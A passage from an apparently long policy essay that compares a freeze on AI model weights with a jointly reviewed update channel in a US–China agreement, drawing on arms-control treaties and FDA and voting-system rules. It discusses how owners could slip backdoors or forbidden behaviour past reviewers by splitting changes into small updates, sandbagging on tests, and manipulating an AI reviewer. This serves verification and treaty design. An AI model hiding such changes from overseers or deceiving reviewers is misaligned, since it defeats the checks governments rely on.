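The changes Article VII allowed therefore depended on the treaty's prohibitions. Article VI barred new early-warning radars except on the edge of a party's own territory, facing outward. In the 1980s the United States set out to replace its old radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with much more capable ones. The Soviet Union protested that these were new radars in forbidden places, while the United States called them modernised versions of radars that had stood there before 1972. The word "modernization" couldn't settle the dispute because the treaty didn't specify how much a radar could change before it became a different radar.

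The other big dispute was about technology that didn't exist in 1972. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* lists the passages that people cited in the compliance debate, including a ban on developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which was planning a defence in space, argued that the ban on development and testing didn't cover systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers. Many of the treaty's defenders disagreed.

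An agreement that listed fine-tuning, adapters and reinforcement learning would lead to the same argument as soon as somebody invented another way to change a model. One already exists, since Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights without training. Requiring a review whenever the hash changes would avoid that argument.

### START's notifications and exhibitions

START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, replaced most of the guesswork about new missiles with measurements and mandatory disclosure. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* provides that, unless the treaty prohibits it, "modernization and replacement of strategic offensive arms may be carried out". But neither side could build a new type of heavy ICBM or increase the launch-weight or throw-weight of an existing one. An AI agreement could likewise freeze the models that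 worry the other side most and allow updates to the rest.

The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* uses wider margins than SALT II for most measurements. A missile counted as new if its launch-weight, its length without the front section or the length of its first stage changed by at least 10%, or if the diameter of its first stage changed by at least 5%. It also counted as new if its throw-weight rose by at least 21% and the length of its first stage changed by at least 5%. As in SALT II, a missile with a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant was also new.

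START's wider margins make sense because classifying a missile as new had different consequences under the two treaties. SALT II banned new types, so a party wanted its missile to count as an existing type. Under START, a party couldn't increase the number of warheads attributed to an existing type, but a new type got its own number. A party might therefore want to call a slightly altered missile new. Under an update channel, owners would presumably try to get changes classed as minor, so the definition of a minor change should be narrow.

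A party that developed a new missile had to follow a timetable in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*:

1. At least 48 hours before the first prototype left the factory, the party declared its dimensions, launch-weight and maximum calculated throw-weight, and where it was built.
2. The party declared the missile a new type within five days of the twentieth test flight, or at least 30 days before the first deployment, if that was earlier. It could also trigger the declaration sooner by choosing to have the missile counted.
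3. Between 15 and 30 days after this declaration, the party exhibited the missile so that the other side's inspectors could check the measurements.

During test flights, the testing party also had to broadcast its onboard measurements without encryption or jamming, and give the other side recordings afterwards. Each side could make exceptions for up to 11 flights a year.

A party might have tested a missile with a light load to make it look less capable. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* guarded against this by requiring the greatest throw-weight shown in tests to be at least the calculated maximum that the missile could carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres if launched from a submarine. Reviewers of an AI update face the same problem with sandbagging, but they have no formula for calculating a model's maximum ability.

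Under START, a country could introduce most new missiles without its rival's approval, but it had to declare and show them, and the rival could complain. This worked partly because each side could respond to a new missile with weapons of its own. But notice of a change gives little protection to a government that relies on a particular AI model to behave well, for example because the model controls part of a power grid.

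### What the joint commission did

START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission met whenever either side asked. It could discuss complaints, agree on measures to make the treaty work better, and consider how the treaty applied to entirely new kinds of weapon. A party had to report such a weapon no later than 30 days after its first test flight, unless the commission had already taken up the question. The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission had a similar role and could approve and amend regulations on procedures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

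Much of the START commission's work was mundane. Notes in the published text refer to agreements numbered up to 45, one of which covers requests for spare parts and training for the equipment each side used to play the other's test recordings. A joint review body for AI would probably spend much of its time on similar matters, such as which version of a mathematical library to use in the sealed room.

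START also had a useful rule for a case that the negotiators couldn't settle in advance. A formula in the treaty set a minimum number of warheads for certain new missiles. If the front section had a fundamentally new design, the commission had to agree on whether the formula applied. Until the commission agreed, each missile counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which its type had been tested, so a deadlock didn't leave the missiles uncounted. Each side could have at most two such new types.

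An update channel could have a similar default. For instance, if reviewers disagreed about an update, the owner might be allowed to use it on a small number of declared chips while the reviewers kept testing it.

START stayed in force for its full 15 years, until December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). This shows that rivals can keep detailed rules on changes in place for a long time. It is weaker evidence that the rules on new types made the treaty last, because the Soviet Union collapsed shortly after signing it and relations improved for much of that period.

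### Medical software that may change by plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the closest equivalent to approving in advance how a model will learn. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

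In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks that a predetermined change control plan for AI medical device software describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use.

For example, the plan for a program that looks for signs of pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain the program on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify where the images come from, how the manufacturer keeps test images separate from training images, and how many cases the new version must detect. If a version falls short, the manufacturer doesn't release it. Using the program on children would be a new purpose, so the manufacturer would have to apply again.

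Changes outside a plan follow the FDA's ordinary rules. For most AI devices, a manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". If the manufacturer concludes that a change doesn't meet that test, it records its reasoning and makes the change without a new clearance. The FDA can check those records later.

The FDA's target for an ordinary clearance is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for answers from the company. That would be slow for a frontier AI model, since the frontier moves about 3.5 index points in 90 days at the recent pace of 14 points a year. It would also be far too slow for an urgent repair, so rivals have good reason to agree on some kinds of repair beforehand.

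### Small changes to voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, gives manufacturers less freedom to judge their own changes. Its certification manual has a category for minor changes, called de minimis, which don't "materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability, or operation". A change doesn't qualify if it has an identifiable potential to affect the system's performance and its compliance with the voting standard.

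A manufacturer that wants a change treated as de minimis needs an accredited test laboratory to review and endorse it, and the commission then makes the final decision. This is quicker than a full round of testing and certification. The category originally applied to hardware. In 2019 the commission explained how it applies to software, where the change has to be confined to a discrete component and quick for a laboratory to review.

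This approach seems to suit rivals better than the FDA's rule for ordinary changes, because someone other than the owner looks at every change. A technical team from both countries could take the laboratory's role and decide only whether an update qualifies for the short review.

The table compares how each set of rules sorts changes. The treaties mostly banned any change they didn't specifically allow, while the regulators send such changes to a full review.

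| Rules | Allowed without a special procedure | Allowed on conditions set beforehand | Forbidden, or needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty | Changes that don't amount to reconstruction, a term it left undefined | Defences against air and submarine attack, up to 3,000 tons per ship | Most changes to side armour and main guns |
| SALT II | Missile changes within 5%, with the same stages and propellant | One new light missile per side, with notice of key launches | All other new types of ICBM |
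| ABM Treaty | Modernisation within the treaty's limits | Replacement, with agreed procedures for dismantling | Mobile and space-based systems, among others |
| START | Most missile changes below the thresholds for a new type | Most new types, with notice and an exhibition | New heavy missiles, and some questions left to the commission |
| FDA | Changes that couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness, with a record | Changes described in an authorised plan | Other changes, which need a new application |
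| Election Assistance Commission | None | De minimis changes, after a laboratory's endorsement and the commission's approval | Other modifications, which need testing and certification |

These rules would each treat the March update on foreign tax law differently. Under a rule like SALT II's, the update would need no review if it changed the weights by less than 5%. Under a plan like the FDA's, the owner could install it if tax law was on the list of permitted subjects and the new version passed the agreed tests. Under the voting-system rule, it would probably need a full review, because improving the model's knowledge of tax law changes what it can do.

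### Why a percentage limit works for missiles but not for weights

The arms control thresholds depend on the fact that a missile's length, diameter and weight limit how much fuel and payload it can carry. A missile that has changed by only 2% in every dimension can't carry three times as much. The size of a change to a model's weights is a much poorer guide to its behaviour, since an adapter with fewer than 20,000 numbers can make a large model misbehave on many subjects. A 5% rule for weights would exempt some of the changes that reviewers most need to see.

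The parties could instead set limits on test results, such as how much the refusal rate may change. This is closer to the FDA's approach than to SALT II's. But such limits cover only the behaviour that the tests measure, whereas a missile's size limits its payload whether or not anyone tests it.

Missiles are also easier to monitor than AI models. They take years to develop, and the other side can see each test flight on radar, so notice periods of 48 hours or 30 days are workable. An owner can fine-tune a model indoors in a few minutes, and the rival would have no way to check the owner's declaration unless it was already monitoring the chips.

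The regulators' rules cover software, but they rely on enforcement powers that a rival doesn't have. The FDA can keep a device off the American market, inspect the company's records and go to court, so a manufacturer has good reason to be honest when it decides that a change is too small to report. The Election Assistance Commission has less power because federal certification is voluntary, but it can withdraw a certificate, and many states require one. If an American review body caught a Chinese laboratory installing an unapproved update, it could only complain, ask its own government to retaliate, or recommend leaving the agreement. A Chinese body would have the same limited options against an American laboratory.

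The FDA also doesn't sell X-ray software, and the law requires it to protect companies' trade secrets. Reviewers from a rival government would be judging a competitor's product, so they might benefit from delaying an update or from what they learned while reviewing it.

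## Which design holds up when a party stalls, spies or cheats?

A freeze gives a rival fewer chances to misuse its role as reviewer, because there is almost nothing to review. With an update channel, the rival's reviewers can delay a change, learn from it or miss what is wrong with it. But a freeze gives the owner a stronger reason to leave the agreement, because the gap between the model it may use and the best one it could build keeps growing. Comparing the two designs requires arithmetic, simple models of how states behave, and inference from proposals for other AI agreements.

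### Reviewers who keep asking for one more test

Suppose China submits an update and the American reviewers keep asking for more tests. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, the Chinese owner would lose about 1.2 points of progress for each month of delay. China would find it hard to prove bad faith, because an honest reviewer worried about hidden behaviour might ask for the same tests.

The agreement can at least settle what happens in the meantime, and there are three obvious options.

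| If the reviewers don't agree | What a stalling reviewer gains | What a dishonest owner gains |
|---|---|---|
| The old version stays in service | The rival's model falls behind | Nothing |
| The update goes ahead after a deadline | Nothing | A chance to slip something past overworked reviewers |
| The model has to stop running | Power to switch off the rival's model | Nothing |

If the old version stays in service, an owner whose updates are all blocked is no worse off than under a freeze, apart from the wasted effort and whatever the reviewers learned from the submissions. Keeping the old version in service seems the best default for most updates. Approving updates automatically when reviewers miss a deadline would encourage the owner to file 200 in a week, so it would need a limit on submissions. MIRI's online draft treaty approves a training run if the agency doesn't respond within 30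 days, but it also lets the agency extend that period, so reviewers could still stall.

Sensible precautions can lead to a rule that stops the model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine AI chips with a built-in security processor that could report what the chip computes or block forbidden work. In their basic scheme, all the major states must sign any change to the chips' rules, and each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months so that nobody can keep using an old one. If the states can't agree on the next version in time, the chips lock, so one government could threaten to disable everyone else's chips by withholding its signature.

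Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the current version. With only two parties, a majority means both of them, so either could still block an extension. Letting each party extend the current version alone would solve this, but a state could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. In an update channel, replay would expose an operator that secretly kept using an old version of a model.

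The rivals could also release updates in pairs, so that the American March update and the Chinese one go into service on the same day. A party that stalled would then delay its own update too. This works best if both sides want updates equally often. If one side releases twice as many, the other delays only one of its own updates for every two it stalls.

### What reviewers can carry out in their heads

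Although reviewers can't take a hard drive out of the sealed room, they can still remember ideas they saw there. For example, a reward rule that makes a model much better at mathematics might be only one sentence long.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four dangers of joint safety work. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a rival a chance to plant a backdoor. They judge that research on verification methods and shared protocols is easier for rivals to cooperate on than joint infrastructure or evaluations. An update channel depends on evaluations, often monthly ones.

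A rough calculation shows how much leakage could matter. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through knowledge it picks up from the leader. In the simplest version, if the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month using borrowed knowledge. With a six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months, both taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario, δ is about 13%. If reviewing the leader's updates doubled δ, the follower would catch up in about eight months. Gan didn't model reviews, and nobody has measured δ, so the example shows only that a leader has reason to worry. Two rivals at the same level would learn from each other and might gain equally.

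The parties could limit what reviewers see. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first. Reviewers of an update could similarly receive test scores and a few flagged examples instead of the full training recipe, but then they could not check the training data for openly harmful examples.

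A freeze leaks much less information than jointly approved updates. The rival learns a lot at the January inspection, but afterwards it receives only hashes and verdicts. An owner that fears spying more than it values updates should therefore prefer a freeze.

### One forbidden change in fifty pieces

Suppose that a party submits 50 harmful updates and that each review misses a harmful update 1% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is

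1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

This assumes that all 50 updates are harmful and that the reviews are independent, so a miss in one review doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next. It also assumes that the channel stays open after dozens of rejections. If the parties closed it after reviewers caught three harmful updates, the chance would fall to about 3%.

A 1% miss rate is optimistic, though. If reviewers missed 42% of harmful updates, matching the AuditBench agent's miss rate with its best tool, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of three harmful updates got through. Real reviewers should do better, since they can compare the model with its earlier version.

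Independence is also doubtful when the same team uses the same tools every time. The 1% might be a blind spot, such as a trigger phrase in a language that no tester speaks. An owner whose change fell outside the blind spot would gain nothing by submitting the same kind of change 50 times, but an owner that knew about the blind spot would need only one attempt.

A patient owner could instead divide one forbidden change into 50 small updates. Shao and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests that succeeded with a coding agent rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Spread evenly over 50 updates, that rise is 0.4 percentage points per update. If reviewers tested each version with 1,000 new harmful requests, they should expect about four more successes than last time. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so every update could pass.

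If reviewers instead compared each version with the January model, they would probably notice the trend by the fifth update, with nine-tenths of the change still to come. The January model would comply with about 6 of the 1,000 requests, and the version after the fifth update with about 26. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

The comparison is less useful if the pieces are harmless until the last one arrives. One update could teach the model to recognise a phrase, another could teach it an action, and a third could connect the two. Testing the behaviour of the first two versions might reveal nothing, and the third update could be tiny. Reviewers should therefore add up all the changes since January and examine the total with the same tools they use for a single update.

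Comparing the current model with the January version gets harder over time, because a year of honest updates on many subjects also produces large and confusing differences. The parties could keep the January model as the reference for behaviour that should never change, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks, and judge new abilities against the latest approved version. Freezing the weights avoids most of this work, but any exceptions for software or stored notes still need to be checked against the same fixed reference.

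### A security hole on a Friday evening

Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that gets the inspected model to help attack power grids. The owner can't retrain the model to refuse if the weights are frozen. An update channel with ordinary reviews lets the owner retrain it, but approval may then take weeks.

A workable rule for emergencies would let the owner install a repair first and submit it for review afterwards. The owner would file the usual hashes, show by replay that the declared data produced the change, and put the repaired model into service the same night. If the reviewers didn't approve the repair within two weeks, the owner would have to return to the old version and restrict its use until the flaw was fixed.

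The owner might hesitate to tell its rival about the hole, although sharing could help both sides if the same attack works on both models. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A repair that blocks one kind of request may also be simple enough to explain without revealing secrets, unlike one that depends on a new training method.

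The two governments' new channel for AI incidents could carry such warnings. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that they also expected to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article doesn't mention joint review of model changes, which an emergency repair would need in addition to a warning, under either a freeze or an update channel.

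### When does it pay to stay in the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie describe a simple game between two powers. If both cooperate, they keep the present balance of power and avoid the major risks, and each gets a value of 1. If one defects, the other abandons the agreement too, and they race. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. With P(doom) as the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and P(W | D) as the chance that the first to defect wins, cooperation pays as long as

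U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

If each side values winning 1.5 times as much as cooperating and expects a 10% chance of catastrophe, defecting is better than cooperating only if the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If each side values winning twice as much as cooperating, the threshold falls to 56%.

Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable at any P(W | D) once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). But their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), because P(W | D) can't be more than 1. For U(W) = 1.5, cooperation is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 33%, not 67%.

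The result depends heavily on values that nobody can measure. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a government would probably rather lose to a rival than go extinct. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit drops to 68%. The value of cooperating also depends on the design. A freeze prevents repairs and improvements, and if this lowers the value of cooperating from 1 to 0.9, the limit drops from 74% to 67%. An update channel preserves more of that value for most owners, but a leader that expects to lose secrets through reviews might value it little more than a freeze.

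Agreements can also differ in what happens after somebody cheats. If the parties only verify each other's conduct, a defector can break the rules at any moment, but the other side can respond as soon as it finds out. This keeps the first defector's chance of winning fairly close to 50%. However, both sides still have all their unrestricted chips, a reserve that Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". If the agreement collapses, both can immediately use those chips for everything it prohibited, so the resulting race may be sudden and dangerous.

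The alternative is to build the rules into the chips, so that no party can simply withdraw. But if one state secretly finds a way around the rules, its rival's chips remain restricted, perhaps for months. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, unless a short period of cheating could bring a decisive advantage.

A freeze or an update channel that relies on hashes and replay provides verification, not prevention. The operator can still load other weights, although the inspector may find out afterwards. The rivals could instead build chips that run only approved weights. For a freeze, each chip would need one hash and no further signatures. For an update channel, both governments would have to sign every new hash, so the chips would not run an update while either side's reviewer stalled.

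### Leaving with a better model ready

The overhang, or the gap between the models in use and the best unused ones, grows faster under a freeze. If both sides froze the models they use for two years but kept developing successors, at the recent pace each would have an unused model about 28 points better, and whichever left the agreement first could start using its own the same day. If owners instead submitted their best work to an update channel every month, the models in use would stay much closer to the frontier, and leaving would bring only a small improvement. But the channel wouldn't require owners to submit their best work, and an owner planning to leave would hold it back.

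*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends requiring four months' notice before a party leaves an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to draw level with the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at that point could resume development in time to stay ahead. Four months is short but not unusual for a treaty. START required six months' notice, its successor New START three, and the Washington Naval Treaty two years.

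Finke chose the notice period to protect members from outsiders, and it does less against a member that already has another model ready. The side left behind could gain perhaps 5 points in four months if it restarted immediately, but the departing member might jump 28. The notice period also helps only if the departing member waits for it to end before using its new model, and under Finke's assumptions little except its reputation would make it wait. Notice can still allow time for talks. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed its decision before the period ended, though it withdrew ten years later.

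Gan shows why the side left behind may have less time to respond the longer a pause lasts. He considers a pause in which both countries stop improving AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed development could close it faster each year. In his example, closing the gap would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore work at the start of the pause but detect it too late after a year.

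In the same example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than either side gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations and says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. The numbers also apply to a halt to all capability research, which is stricter than a freeze on one model.

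He finds that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, because it makes cheating unprofitable. But at that rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A rival that depends on the inspected model for something vital should want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

### Could a mixed design do better?

A freeze could come up for renewal on fixed dates. In Gan's model, a secret programme can't overtake the other side during a pause if the pause will end before it can catch up. After two years of chip growth, five-month terms would be short enough to prevent this, but one-year terms would not. Renewal helps only if inspectors look for hidden programmes before each new term, since otherwise the terms add up to one long freeze.

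Finke warns that companies confident of a fixed expiry date would spend the preceding months getting ready to expand, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. A date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that the danger has passed. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed states the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should end.

Finke's solution is a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose such conditions. If the members can't accept them by the end of the five years, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. Five years would be far too long to freeze weights, since the frontier would move 70 points at the recent pace. By contrast, Finke's agreement limits only computing power, so models would continue to improve through better algorithms and data.

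Finke's idea of setting a condition for relaxing limits does apply here. Both sides could plant changes in test models, then replace the freeze with an update channel once a joint review team had found an agreed share of them. Finke cautions that interested parties will try to influence any such condition. In this case, a government that preferred the freeze could tell its reviewers to fail the test.

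The rivals could also freeze a base model and allow one small adapter on top. Each new adapter would replace the previous one instead of adding to it, so reviewers would always compare the result with the same base model, and small changes couldn't accumulate without limit. The owner could make many repairs this way but probably couldn't match a new generation of models. Every replacement, however small, would still need testing.

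The parties could save time by reviewing repairs more quickly than new abilities, if they could tell the two apart. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet" for chip rules, under which the rules may only become more permissive, so that users can accept new versions without fear of tighter restrictions. A ratchet for repairs would work in the opposite direction, allowing quick review only if an update raised no score on an agreed list of capability tests. Bucknall and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for making models safer, also makes them perform better, so some genuine repairs would not qualify.

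For low-risk uses, the parties could approve updates automatically and audit some of them later. If auditors examine a random fifth of all updates, an owner that submits ten harmful ones has an 89% chance of having at least one audited. But the audit might miss the problem, or come after the model has already done damage. That risk might be acceptable for a translation service, where the operator can restore the old version and correct the mistakes, but not for a system that controls a power grid.

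A neutral body could break deadlocks and reduce direct spying, but rivals would argue about who appoints it, and both countries' intelligence services would have strong reasons to infiltrate it. Finke expects governments to see an expert council's power over relaxing limits as a loss of sovereignty, because they might weigh the risks differently than the council does. Bucknall and colleagues add that states and companies have used international standards bodies to advance their own interests, but think the most influential bodies still work well.

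An AI system that both sides trust could read the whole dataset in the sealed room, test the model, and approve or reject the update. Both sides would then erase the system's records, so the rival would learn at most one bit per update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes evaluation by a mutually trusted AI as very useful but dependent on favourable advances in the technology.

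The owner could also try to manipulate this AI reviewer, because the owner writes the examples it reads. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an order would break a particular treaty. It warns that attackers can hijack agents through text, and that AI systems tend to agree with their users. Even if developers designed the reviewer to follow the treaty, the rivals would still have to inspect and freeze it, or agree on an update channel for it too.

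### Conditions that favour each design

Reviewers can't yet reliably find changes that an owner has tried to hide, so each extra update gives a dishonest owner another chance to hide one. For a model that a rival depends on, the safest choice today seems to be a short, renewable freeze with a narrow exception for urgent repairs. Better review methods would be the best reason to move to a full update channel.

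Faster progress makes long freezes harder to sustain. At the recent pace, a model frozen for three months falls about 3.5 points behind, which most owners could probably tolerate. If the pace doubled, it would fall that far behind in six weeks, and the parties would need shorter freeze terms or an update channel. Reviewers would also have less time to study each change, so faster progress doesn't clearly make the channel the better choice unless review speeds up too. If progress slowed to a few points a year, a frozen model would fall behind only slightly, and a freeze would be much easier to run.

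The leader and the follower may want different designs when the lead is large. The leader has more time to respond to cheating but also more secrets to lose in reviews, so it should lean towards a freeze on particular models. The follower would learn more from an update channel. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that states that are behind fear the leader will abandon its promises as the gap grows, so the follower might also want firm terms early. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer the leader concessions to make joining worthwhile.

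Rivals with similar capabilities have less to steal from each other, so they can accept reviews more easily, but they also have less time to react. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Closely matched rivals should therefore freeze only what they can check within days, such as a declared model's responses, and avoid terms that depend on finding a secret programme in time.

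Capable outsiders weaken a freeze on a country's best general-purpose models, because both rivals fall behind while they comply. Scher and colleagues count outside countries among the main threats to their proposed halt, along with secret projects run by participating states. If several outsiders could reach the frontier within a year, the rivals would do better with jointly approved updates or a freeze that either can leave at short notice. If no outsider could, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Outsiders matter much less for a model that runs part of a power grid, since a better model elsewhere doesn't make the inspected one less safe.
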